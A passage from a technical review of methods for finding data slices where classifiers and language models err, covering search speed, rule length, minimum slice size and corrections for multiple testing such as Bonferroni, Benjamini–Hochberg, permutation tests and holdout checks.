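Running times also depend heavily on the software. On the census data with up to three conditions, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds in one programming system and 200.4 seconds in another. Chung and colleagues had reported over 100 seconds for their lattice search on the same data, so published times are weak evidence of which search is better designed.

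### Measuring the promising rules first

SliceLine's shortcut relies on a score built from averages over examples. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) was designed to support other measures as well, such as F1, and to judge slices by their p-values. Adding a condition to a rule can make significance appear or disappear, so AutoSlicer can't safely use it to skip rules. Instead, it chooses a good order for measuring them.

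The program begins with every slice defined by a single condition. As in Slice Finder, it reports the significant slices and doesn't extend them. The others go into a queue, lowest p-value first, on the assumption that a nearly significant slice is more likely than others to contain a significant one. In each round, the program takes slices from the front and extends each one with every allowed condition, one at a time, until it has a set number of new candidates. It measures these and returns the non-significant ones to the queue.

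In tests on a census dataset of 3,918 people, this order found 90% of the significant slices within the first 12,000 candidates. Going level by level or in random order took around 25,000. On a larger dataset of traffic stops, neither an exhaustive search nor a level-by-level search finished in eight hours. The queue did finish, and found 146 significant slices after measuring about 10,000 candidates. When Liu and colleagues let it measure about 66,000, it found 245, so the shorter run had missed many of them. (Some slices in both counts may be products of chance.)

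AutoSlicer would also be slow to reach the pair "great" and "waiting", because each word on its own has an unremarkable p-value and would be placed near the end of the queue. AutoSlicer doesn't discard the words, as iSEA's forest might, but a user who stops early would still miss the pair.

Divisi, by Sivaraman and colleagues, narrows the search by starting from actual texts. It selects 100 by default and considers only rules that at least one of them satisfies. For example, the sarcastic review about the refund in May has 33 tokens, which form only 528 pairs, including "waiting" and "great", and 5,456 triples.

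For each selected text, the program measures each condition the text satisfies on its own, using the data reserved for discovery. It keeps the best 50 and extends each with another condition that is also true of the text. It then ranks the results and repeats, up to three conditions by default, dropping slices that cover less than 1% of the data. This method is called beam search. If only words that are present count as conditions, all 33 tokens of the sarcastic review fit among the best 50, so the search would then measure "great" and "waiting" together. With a longer review, or with absent words allowed, both words might fall outside the 50.

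A slice can turn up only if at least one selected text belongs to it. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the data and the program selects *n* texts at random, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A random sample of 100 texts has a 99% chance of including at least one text from a slice that covers 5% of the data, and a 63% chance if the slice covers 1%. These chances don't depend on the size of the dataset, so the method suits large collections.

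Selecting only from the classifier's errors improves the odds. The Yelp slice described earlier, with its clusters for "back", "years" and "said", covers 1.1% of the reviews but about 9% of the errors. A random selection of 100 reviews would include at least one from this slice 67% of the time. A random selection of 100 errors would almost certainly include at least one, and even 10 errors would do so 61% of the time.

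### How much faster the search has become

In 2022, Hedderich and colleagues left Slice Finder out of their comparison with PREMISE because it didn't finish any run within 12 hours. Their real datasets had between about 2,400 and 23,000 different words. On an ordinary desktop computer, PREMISE took less than 20 minutes for the questions about pictures and less than four hours for the dataset with the largest vocabulary. Searching text for error patterns was therefore already practical, although PREMISE builds one compact set of patterns instead of ranking every slice.

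In 2025, Sivaraman and colleagues tested Divisi on about 200,000 Yelp reviews with 2,000 features, each a cluster of words. They compared it with a lattice search similar to Slice Finder's and with a method that looks for frequent combinations of features, as in shopping-basket analysis. The second method ran out of memory, and Divisi was up to 100 times faster than the lattice search. The time axis on their chart for the reviews is marked from 10 to 1,000 seconds, so the largest gain is roughly from many minutes to well under one. On the census and airline data, which had 12 and 22 features, the lattice search was about as fast as Divisi.

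Accuracy here means the share of the top 50 slices from an exhaustive search that Divisi also returned. This share generally rose as Divisi selected more texts and as the minimum slice size increased. A user can therefore select more texts for a slower but more complete search, or fewer for a faster search that misses more slices. Small slices are the most likely to be missed. The comparison tests only the search, so a slice that both methods return could still be a coincidence in the data.

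The lattice search's success on the reviews also suggests a possible reason for the 12-hour failure. Sivaraman and colleagues ran their own version of the search with a minimum slice size, and it slowed markedly as they lowered that minimum. Slice Finder's published algorithm has no minimum, so it has to keep extending tiny slices. Some of the improvement since 2022 may therefore come from support pruning, which is much older than either tool. The Yelp test also doesn't show how well Divisi would handle 23,000 separate words.

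iSEA computes its rules before the user opens the interface, and a user who wants different thresholds has to wait for a new run. Divisi's search takes seconds or a few minutes, so a developer can look at the first slices, change the ranking or the minimum size, and search again as part of the analysis.

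## How many conditions a rule may have

Faster searches have made long rules easier to find, but such rules are harder to read and may cover too few texts for a reliable error rate. Yuan and colleagues limit iSEA's rules to two conditions for both reasons. However, iSEA's search also tests combinations of three conditions, and the README file published with the code gives no limit. The discrepancy probably matters little, because a rule must also cover at least 5% of the data, and three words rarely occur together that often.

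Divisi allows up to three conditions per rule by default. One of the 13 data scientists who tried it asked for more than one condition per rule, telling Sivaraman and colleagues, "I want to keep it simple, but not that simple." Some failures take two conditions to describe. For example, three participants concluded that the model predicting airline passengers' satisfaction made more mistakes on passengers who gave opposite ratings to different parts of their trip.

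### How fast a slice shrinks

Suppose that 6% of the reviews in the running example contain "refund", 8% contain "late", and the two words occur independently. Then 0.48% (0.06 × 0.08) of the 10,000 reviews contain both, which is 48 reviews. Adding a third independent word with a support of 8% would leave about four.

The fewer reviews a slice has, the less precisely anyone can measure its error rate. For an error rate *p* among *n* reviews, a common approximation to the 95% margin of error is

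1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At an error rate of 15%, the margin is about 3 percentage points for the 600 refund reviews and 10 points for the 48 reviews with both words. The first slice's true error rate therefore plausibly lies between 12% and 18%, above the 10% baseline, but the second slice's could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. The 48 reviews would include about seven errors at 15% and about five at the baseline rate, a difference of about two reviews.

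Words in real reviews are rarely independent. Complaints about deliveries may well contain both "refund" and "late", and if a quarter of the reviews with "refund" also contained "late", the pair would cover 150 reviews, with a margin of 6 points. A larger test set also helps. If the words were independent, 125,000 reviews would include 600 with both, so a limit on conditions that suits a small test set may be too strict for a large one.

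### What a search without a cap returns

Slice Finder has no fixed limit on the number of conditions. Here are some of the slices that Chung and colleagues list for their census data on about 30,000 people. The effect size is the difference in average loss between the slice and everyone else, measured in standard deviations of individual losses.

| Search | Slice | Conditions | People | Effect size |
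|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and lattice | married to a civilian spouse | 1 | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Tree | not married to a civilian spouse, capital gain from 7,298 to just under 8,614, education score under 13 | 4 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Tree | a longer rule ending in "capital loss above 2,231" | 5 or more | 5 | 1.07 |
| Tree | a longer rule ending in "education score above 15" | 6 | 101 | 0.47 |
| Lattice | capital gain of exactly 4,386 | 1 | 67 | 0.94 |

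The slice of seven people has the same effect size as the slice of 14,065, which is possible because effect size doesn't depend on how many people a slice contains. The slice of five has the largest effect size in the table, but five people are too few to conclude much from. If a model got two of five predictions wrong, an exact 95% interval for its error rate would run from about 5% to 85%. The comparison was run without significance tests, which might have removed both small slices.

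A cap of two conditions would also have removed them, but it would have removed the rule that covers 101 people and kept the one that covers 67. The number of conditions is only a rough guide to the size of a slice, so a search needs a separate minimum size.

### What the 5% minimum leaves out

iSEA's minimum support does much of the work of its cap. Two independent, equally common words can pass together only if each appears in at least 22% of the texts. For three words, the figure is 37%. Few words that say much about a text are that common. For "refund" and "late" to pass as a pair, at least 500 of the 600 refund reviews would have to contain "late".

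The minimum applies to single words too, so rare names, dialect words and terms for small groups can't appear in any rule. Suppose speakers of a regional dialect wrote 300 of the 10,000 reviews, and the classifier got 40% of these wrong. Those reviews would account for 120 of the 1,000 errors, and the margin on their error rate would be less than 6 points, which would be strong evidence of a problem. But no rule that picked out only those reviews could reach the minimum of 500.

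The failure might still show up in a broader slice, but with a misleading description. If the 300 reviews were among 1,000 that contained some common word, and the other 700 had the same error rate as the rest of the data, this slice would have an error rate of about 18%. The rule would contain the common word but nothing about the dialect.

iSEA's own example probably doesn't meet the 5% minimum. In a scenario about the sentiment of tweets, Yuan and colleagues show a product manager looking at rules for "isis" and "kim jong un". The tweets come from a 2017 research competition. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues cite, list 11,906 test tweets, and Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019), in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, the competition's own report, list 12,284. By either count, a rule would have to cover about 600 tweets.

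Rosenthal and colleagues collected the test tweets by searching for topics in the news. The version with topic labels has 12,379 tweets on 125 topics, an average of 99 per topic. "Kim jong un" would need about six times that many to reach the minimum. It is less clear whether "Isis" would fall short, because tweets on several topics, such as Aleppo, might mention it. The average suggests that the rules shown came from a search with a lower minimum, although it is an average per topic and not a count of the tweets containing each term.

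Both rules are useful to the product manager in the scenario, who learns that "isis" makes the model more likely to label a tweet negative, even when the tweet neutrally reports news, and that "kim jong un" never occurs in the training data. Rosenthal and colleagues used different topics for training and testing, so one might expect mistakes on unfamiliar names in these tweets. If a typical name appears in about 1% of the tweets, a strict 5% minimum would hide most such mistakes.

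A fixed percentage also means something different for each test set. At a 15% error rate, the smallest slices that iSEA accepts would have these margins:

| Test set | 5% of it | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reviews | 50 | ±9.9 points |
| 10,000 reviews | 500 | ±3.1 points |
| 200,000 reviews | 10,000 | ±0.7 points |

The minimum is too lax for the first test set and needlessly strict for the last, so a minimum number of examples makes more sense. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) used minimums of 1.75% for a dataset of criminal defendants and 0.5% for one of law students, each of which came to about 100 people. If the baseline error rate is 10%, a slice of 100 reviews with a 15% error rate has a margin of error of 7 points, too wide to establish that the slice is worse. At a 40% error rate, the margin is just under 10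 points, so the slice is clearly worse than the baseline, provided the developer chose that slice in advance. A search that tries thousands of slices needs stricter tests.

### Whether the second condition adds anything

Suppose that the classifier gets 96 of the 800 reviews containing "late" wrong, and 12 of the 48 containing both "late" and "refund". The error rates are then 15% for "refund", 12% for "late" and 25% for the pair. The pair looks much worse than either word, but it is also the smallest slice.

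Chung and colleagues report a longer rule only if no shorter version of it already qualifies. This keeps the list short but doesn't measure what each condition contributes. With a threshold of six points for the error gap, the pair of words qualifies but neither word does alone. The pair would still qualify if its error gap were 6.1 points, only 0.8 more than the 5.3 points for "refund" alone.

A more direct check is to remove each condition in turn. Sivaraman and colleagues did this for a slice of prompts to language models, measuring how often both of two sample responses were unsafe. The rate was 84% for prompts that contained a word from the group "enforcement, personnel" and one from the group "law, laws". It was 80% with only the first condition and 52% with only the second, so the second condition could be dropped with little change in the rate.

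Divisi can rank rules by a version of this check called the interaction effect, which is the slice's rate divided by the highest rate among its shorter versions and the whole dataset. In this example, it is 84/80, or 1.05. Pastor and colleagues' software can drop a longer rule when a shorter version deviates from the average nearly as much.

To divide a slice's deviation among its conditions, Pastor and colleagues use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. Let D be a slice's error rate minus the baseline, so that D is 0 when there are no conditions. Add the conditions one at a time and note how much D changes when each one arrives. A condition's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Two conditions have only two orders, so

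value of "refund" = ½ × D(refund) + ½ × [D(both) − D(late)].

With the numbers above, D is 5 points for "refund", 2 for "late" and 15 for both. The value of "refund" is ½ × 5 + ½ × (15 − 2), or 9 points. The value of "late" is ½ × 2 + ½ × (15 − 5), or 6 points. The two values always add up to the pair's deviation, here 15 points. Calculating the values for a longer rule requires the error rate of every shorter version, which the search has already measured because each shorter version covers at least as many examples.

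Pastor and colleagues applied the method to a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score wrongly marked 9% as likely to do so. For men under 25 with more than three prior offences, the figure was 68%, a deviation of 59 points. Without the condition "male", the deviation was still 53 points. Measured by Shapley values, "male" contributed only a small share of the deviation, and age and prior offences contributed most of the rest about equally.

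Shapley values don't show whether two conditions *interact*, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The words "great" and "waiting" in the earlier example each had an error rate of 10% alone and 25% together, so each gets 7.5 points. Two words that each had an error rate of 17.5% alone and 25% together would get the same values. In the first case, the classifier has trouble only with the combination, and a developer might look for more training examples that contain both words. In the second, there may be two separate problems to fix.

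The error rate of the pair doesn't show whether the two conditions interact either. Sivaraman and colleagues also looked for prompts that received one safe and one unsafe response. This happened for 15.9% of all prompts, 29% of prompts that asked for addresses, and over 38% of those that also contained "try" or "trying". These rates could arise without an interaction. If prompts with "try" or "trying" had a rate of 25% by themselves, adding the two increases to the average would already give about 38%.

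To check for an interaction between "refund" and "late", a developer can split the reviews into four groups that don't overlap:

| | Without "late" | With "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "refund" | 826 / 8,648 = 9.6% | 84 / 752 = 11.2% |
| With "refund" | 78 / 552 = 14.1% | 12 / 48 = 25% |

Starting from the 9.6% for reviews with neither word, "refund" alone adds 4.6 points and "late" alone adds 1.6. If the effects simply added up, the reviews with both words would have an error rate of about 16%. Multiplying the effects instead gives about 17%. (The choice matters more when the effects are large. If one word doubles a 10% error rate and another triples it, adding predicts 40% for the pair and multiplying predicts 60%.)

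The observed error rate of 25% is well above both predictions, but the difference is only about four errors. With 48 reviews, the margin of error is 12 points, so the true rate could easily be 16%. The developer would need more reviews with both words to tell whether the combination is a problem in its own right.

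## Testing whether a slice is real or a product of chance

A margin of error is valid only if someone chose the slice before looking at the errors. A search tries thousands of slices and shows the worst ones, some of which will look bad only by luck. A single slice that the developer suspected beforehand provides a baseline for seeing how much this matters.

### One slice chosen in advance

Suppose a developer always thought that refund reviews might be a problem. The null hypothesis is that their true error rate is the same as that of other reviews. In that case the 600 refund reviews should contain about 60 errors, but they contain 90. A common test divides the error gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

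z = (error rate inside − error rate outside) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)),

where p is the baseline error rate, n is the number of reviews in the slice and m is the number outside it. This gives 0.0532 / 0.0126, or about 4.2. If the null hypothesis were true, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, with a probability of about 0.00001. That probability is the one-sided p-value.

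The calculation relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is less accurate for such unlikely results. Fisher's exact test, which PREMISE uses as a filter, considers every way of distributing the 1,000 errors among the 10,000 reviews and finds the share that put at least 90 in the slice. Here that share is about 0.00004. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) warns that approximations like z overstate significance when counts are small, and calls Fisher's test a safe choice unless the analyst wants the largest ratios.

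iSEA shows a p-value or a 95% interval for each rule. Yuan and colleagues state the null hypothesis the wrong way round, as the claim that the slice's error rate exceeds the baseline. With that null hypothesis, a small p-value would be evidence that the slice is *not* worse than average, and the refund rule's p-value would be close to 1. They present small p-values elsewhere as support for a rule, so the mistake is probably only in the wording.

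The interval comes from the bootstrap. The program draws 600 reviews at random from the refund slice, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates their error rate. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, here about 12% to 18%. Significance depends on whether the interval includes the baseline. Yuan and colleagues describe a narrower interval as more significant, but a slice of 5,000 reviews with an error rate of exactly 10%, the baseline, would have a narrow interval and no error gap.

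iSEA's comparison with the whole test set, slice included, can also make a large slice look less significant than it is. Take the earlier example of a broad rule that covers 5,000 reviews and 550 errors. Compared with the other 5,000 reviews, it has a z of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.0004. If a program compared it with all 10,000 as though these were a separate sample, z would be 1.9 and the p-value about 0.03. Yuan and colleagues don't say which test they use, so it is unclear how much this affects their results.

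AutoSlicer, by Liu and colleagues, makes the same comparison more safely by resampling the whole test set and recalculating both rates each time, so the overlap causes no problem. But it resamples only 20 times, so its estimate of the standard error (the typical size of a chance gap) is off by around 16%. Borderline slices can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next. In the census data, a partial search of about 30,000 candidates found 374 significant slices, while an exhaustive search of about 64,000 found 303. Liu and colleagues attribute such reversals to the randomness of the resampling.

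The test result for a rule with two conditions also depends on which examples the slice is compared with. *meval* (2025) proposes comparing it with examples that meet none of its conditions. For "refund and late", the error rate is 25%, compared with 9.6% for reviews that contain neither word, but this gap includes whatever each word contributes alone. For longer rules, the tutorial recommends a stricter test that compares the slice only with other examples that meet the shorter rule. The pair has a p-value of about 0.002 against all other reviews, but about 0.04 against refund reviews without "late", so much of the evidence for the pair was evidence about refunds.

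### Slice Finder's two thresholds

Slice Finder requires a slice's gap in loss to be both significant and large. For significance, Chung and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different sizes and variances:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂).

Here μ is the average loss, σ is the standard deviation of the individual losses and n is the number of examples, with 1 for the slice and 2 for the rest. The second requirement is a minimum effect size:

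effect size = √2 × (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The formulas also work with error labels, where a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as a loss of 0. The refund slice then has a t of about 3.6 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.0002. This p-value is higher than the earlier ones because Welch's test uses the variance inside the slice, which is larger at an error rate of 15% than at 10%. Three reasonable tests of the same counts give p-values from 0.00001 to 0.0002.

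The refund slice has an effect size of 0.16. Chung and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In several experiments they used a threshold of 0.4, which the refund slice would reach only if its error rate were about 24%. At that threshold, Slice Finder would never report the slice, however strong the evidence that the gap is real.

The effect-size threshold is needed because almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough data. Suppose a test set has a million reviews, and the classifier gets 10.2% of one half wrong and 9.8% of the other. The z is 6.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect size is only 0.013, which few developers would care about.

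### What a search does to a p-value

A p-value of 0.05 means that luck would produce such a result one time in 20. After many tests, such results are no longer surprising. If *m* tests are independent and no slice is really worse, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵐ.

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025). The expected number of false findings grows in proportion to the number of tests. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2011) gives the example of 1,000 random rules, of which about 50 would pass. A search over 500 tokens and their 124,750 pairs tests 125,250 rules, so up to about 6,260 could pass even if none were real.

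Setting a minimum support lowers this number, because it would remove most pairs of words. Whether a pair is common enough doesn't depend on the classifier's errors, so dropping rare pairs doesn't favour rules that look bad by luck.

Neither iSEA's paper nor AutoSlicer's describes any correction for the number of tests. In two exhaustive searches at a p-value threshold of 0.01, AutoSlicer found 317 significant slices among 30,000 candidates and 303 among 63,861. Chance alone could produce up to about 300 in the first search and 640 in the second. These figures aren't directly comparable with the reported counts, which leave out slices that lie inside other significant ones. Many of the reported slices may well be real, but finding 300 significant slices is not, on its own, evidence that any of them are.

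The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false finding, known as the family-wise error rate, to at most 5%. For 500 single tokens, the p-value limit is 0.0001. The refund rule passes with the z-test or Fisher's test and narrowly fails with Welch's. For all 125,250 rules, the limit is 0.0000004, and the refund rule fails every test. It would need 99 errors instead of 90 to pass Fisher's test.

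The right number of tests also depends on how the search chose its 500 tokens. iSEA's random forest selects tokens that help predict the errors, and iSEA then uses the same errors to calculate the p-values. If 2,000 tokens have nothing to do with the errors, about 100 of them will have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. A filter that keeps the 500 tokens that appear most strongly connected to the errors will keep all 100, so one in five of the tested tokens will pass instead of one in 20.

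The correction should therefore count every token the forest could have used. By the earlier estimate, at most 2,940 tokens could reach 5% support in a test set of 10,000 reviews, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.000017. The refund rule's p-value is just below that threshold with the z-test but above it with Fisher's exact test, so the rule is borderline even when treated as a single word.

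### Why the largest gap is usually overstated

Selection distorts the size of an error gap as well as its p-value. Suppose 1,000 words each appear in 600 reviews and none is related to the errors. Their measured error rates will mostly lie within 2.4 points of the 10% baseline, but the highest will be about 14%. If each word appeared in only 50 reviews, the highest would be around 25%. A list sorted by error rate therefore tends to start with small slices whose error rates are high by chance.

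Testing for significance can also exaggerate the error rates of real slices. Suppose the true error rate for refund reviews is 12.5%. In a test set with 600 of them, the z-test would give a p-value below 0.0001 only about 8% of the time. When it did, the measured error rate would average about 15%, because only samples with unusually many errors could pass. A strict threshold reduces false findings but worsens this exaggeration for real slices with modest gaps. A developer who expects to remove 30 excess errors by fixing refund reviews may find that there were only 15.

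### Deciding which rules to report

Bonferroni's guarantee is stricter than most developers need, since a few false leads in a long list do little harm. Liu, Zhang and Wong argue that rule mining is exploratory, so it often makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported rules that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that satisfies

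p-value ≤ rank × 0.05 / m.

It then reports that rule and every rule ranked above it. Here are the five lowest p-values from an invented search over 500 tokens:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("refund") | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

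Bonferroni reports only the "refund" rule. If no rule after the fourth meets its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg reports the first four. It includes the third, which misses its own limit, because the fourth meets its limit.

The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlation. Mined rules can overlap in complicated ways, so some tools use a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, which is valid for any correlation. For 500 tests, it divides every limit by about 6.8, so the first limit falls to 0.000015. With the p-values in the table, no rule would pass.

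Both methods need to know the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder can't know this number, because it stops when it has enough slices and a user may then ask for more, so Chung and colleagues chose alpha-investing. The search begins with a budget, for example 0.05, and risks part of it on each test. If the result is significant, the budget grows. If not, the search loses the part it risked. Alpha-investing limits the expected number of false findings divided by the expected total number of findings, which is close to the false discovery rate but not identical.

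Slice Finder risks its whole budget on every test. If applied literally, this rule leaves nothing for later tests after the first test that fails to find a significant result, so the order is crucial. Slice Finder tests the rules with the fewest conditions first, and among those it starts with the largest slices, on the assumption that most real findings come early.

However, Slice Finder tests only slices that have already reached the effect-size threshold, and it measures effect size on the same data. In the running example, a slice of 30 reviews with an effect size of 0.4 has a t-statistic close to 2, which is enough to pass at the 5% level. Out of 10,000 slices of 30 reviews with no connection to the errors, roughly a hundred would reach 0.4 by chance, and nearly all of those would pass the significance test. The test is useful mainly for slices of fewer than 30 reviews.

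Chung and colleagues compared Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and alpha-investing on census data and found that alpha-investing gave slightly more accurate slices. They contradict themselves about Bonferroni's false discovery rate, describing it first as lower than that of the other methods and then as high. On the same set of p-values, every rule that passes Bonferroni also passes Benjamini–Hochberg, so there is no general reason to expect Bonferroni to produce more false findings.

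### Shuffling the errors

Bonferroni treats every rule as a new chance to be fooled. But "customer", "service" and "customer service" may cover nearly the same reviews, so they give luck little more opportunity than one rule would. A permutation test takes this into account:

1. Shuffle the error labels among the reviews, leaving the texts alone. No rule now has a real connection to the errors.
2. Calculate the p-value of every rule and write down the lowest.
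3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the 1,000 lowest p-values.
4. Use the 50th as the limit for the real data. Only 5% of the shuffled searches produced anything better.

The same idea works with the largest z instead of the lowest p-value, and is then called a maximum-statistic test. If many rules overlap, the shuffled searches produce fewer extreme results, so the limit is less strict than Bonferroni's.

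Liu, Zhang and Wong found that this approach detected real rules better than direct corrections or a holdout check, but required a lot of computation. They reduced the computation by finding the common patterns only once, since shuffling the errors doesn't change which records contain a pattern. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) later cut the running time by up to a factor of 1,000 relative to the best previous program. Testing 125,250 rules with 1,000 shuffles requires about 125 million error counts, which an ordinary computer can handle.

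Shuffling can also correct for iSEA's random forest, provided the program trains a new forest on each shuffled copy. The limit then reflects everything the search did with the error labels. If the program kept the original 500 tokens throughout, the test would not correct for the bias from choosing them.

### Checking on examples the search never saw

The other remedy is to split the labelled examples in two, search one part for rules, and test those rules on the other part, the holdout set. It doesn't matter how many rules the search tried, or how it tried them, because it didn't use the holdout errors. Only the rules tested on the holdout set count towards the number of tests. The holdout set also gives a fair estimate of each rule's error gap, as long as nobody then uses it to choose among the rules.

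Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes data splitting as "assumption-free" but says it may find less. Suppose a developer divides the 10,000 reviews in half and tests the ten best rules from the first half on the second. If 45 of the 300 refund reviews in the second half are errors, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.003. The Bonferroni limit for ten tests is 0.005, so the refund rule, which failed the correction for 125,250 tests, now passes. With 44 errors it would fail. Even if the true error rate for refund reviews were 15%, the rule would have only about an even chance of passing.

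In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched five tabular datasets for slices in which a classifier was unusually bad at ranking positive examples above negative ones. They compared each slice's score on holdout data with the scores of 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. Of the 25 slices with the largest gaps (five from each dataset), only one passed this test. These slices had 22 to 29 examples on average, close to the minimum of 20.

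Siegl and colleagues then changed the score to favour larger slices with a more even mix of classes, and to give credit for extra conditions only if they improved on the shorter rule. On the four larger tables, between 22 and 99 of the top 100 slices passed. On the smallest table, which had 690 rows, none of the 41 slices passed. This may partly be because a test on so few examples rarely detects anything, so a slice that fails may still be real.

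### Decoys and a holdout set in JANUS

*Measurement Under Selection* combines shuffling with a holdout check in a procedure called JANUS. An auditor first fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long". JANUS measures each property's error gap on the discovery half of the data. It then makes decoys by shuffling the yes/no values of properties from the list among the examples. A decoy applies to as many examples as the original property but has no real connection to the errors.

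The decoys set the threshold. For any size of gap, in either direction, JANUS estimates the share of chance findings as

(L / K) × D / R,

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of real properties and decoys with a gap at least that large. It picks the lowest threshold at which the estimate is 10% or less. Suppose there are 41 properties and 100 decoys, and three decoys reach some threshold. Luck should then bring about 1.2 of the 41 properties that far, so at least 13 would have to reach it.

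Properties that pass are then tested on the holdout half. To count as confirmed, a property must have enough examples on both sides and a gap of at least ten percentage points in the same direction as before. The refund rule's gap is about five points, so it could pass only by luck, and more data would make that less likely.

The paper reports three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. In one of them, the researchers built the difficulty in themselves. The model had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and in half of the 160 questions this took a long chain of lookups. The model made 58 mistakes, and JANUS confirmed six properties:

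| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap, discovery half | Gap, holdout half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 points | 48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Long chain, flat format | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
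| Needed rows placed late | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of these are versions of the same problem, and the sixth marks easier questions. The three largest gaps all shrank on the holdout half, as expected after selection, and the three smallest grew.

The other audits used public benchmarks, where nobody knew the real error patterns. The model answered 150 MuSiQue questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, and got 44% wrong. It got 51% wrong on 115 LongBench v2 questions about long documents. JANUS confirmed none of the seven properties it tested on MuSiQue or the 41 it tested on LongBench v2.

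SliceLine, which ranks slices by a score without testing significance, still found slices with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench v2. The worst LongBench slice combined a short context, much overlap between question and context, and few named entities. But JANUS tested only properties from its own list, not these slices. One of the MuSiQue slices depended on a property that JANUS had excluded because it was true of 141 of the 150 questions. The comparison therefore shows that a search can produce striking slices from data in which a separate check confirms nothing, but not that those particular slices were false.

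A separate analysis of LongBench v2 measured some gaps in the discovery half and again in the holdout half. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least ten points in the discovery half, but only one gap was larger than 95% of the decoys' gaps. Inputs with a high density of named entities had an error rate 36 points *lower*. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction for all 34 properties raised this gap's original p-value from 0.008 to 0.28. In the holdout half, the gap shrank to 5 points, which is consistent with selection having exaggerated it, although a true gap of moderate size remains possible.

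### How often JANUS is wrong

The researchers measured false reports by shuffling the errors within each half 50,000 times, so anything JANUS confirmed had to be false. They measured power, the chance of detecting a real gap, by simulating one property that raised the error rate from 40% by a set amount.

| Audit | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | Detects 5 points | Detects 10 points | Detects 15 points |
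|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

(The Benjamini–Hochberg column uses a 10% limit and the same holdout check. The last three columns are for JANUS.)

In the LongBench setup, JANUS was more likely to confirm a slice when there was no real gap than to confirm a real gap of 15 points. The holdout check lowered the false-report rate, which would have been 23% without it. In a second simulation, increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

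The low power comes mostly from small samples. An ordinary test at the 5% significance level needs about 770 examples, half of them in the slice, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%. Each half of the MuSiQue audit had 75 examples. JANUS reached 80% power only for gaps of about 36 points in the smaller lists of properties and 46 points in LongBench. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore weak evidence against gaps of 5 to 15 points, which many developers would want to know about.

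The decoys offered no advantage over standard permutation tests and corrections. With the same data and holdout check, these confirmed two to six of the linked-table properties, depending on the method, and none on the benchmarks. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit confirmed the same six properties as JANUS and produced fewer false reports in the simulations. A developer who already has a fixed list of properties therefore has little reason to use decoys.

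A rule can also pass or fail because of how the data happened to be split. When the researchers repeated the linked-table audit with 200 different splits, the long-chain rule passed every time, but the rule that added an indirect question and confusing rows passed only 132 times. Repeating the split takes little computation and helps identify findings that depend on a particular split, but it doesn't provide new evidence because every split reuses the same answers.

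### Patterns that a language model proposes

Language models can now choose which inputs to try and decide from the results which patterns to report. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested five such methods on text and image generators, looking for patterns such as longer recipes in French than in English. None of the methods used a statistical test, and all had false discovery rates of about 40% or more. Madras and colleagues estimated these rates by retesting each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

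Their remedy was to spend half the queries on the search and half on testing, using *e-values* in place of p-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against it. One can convert a p-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

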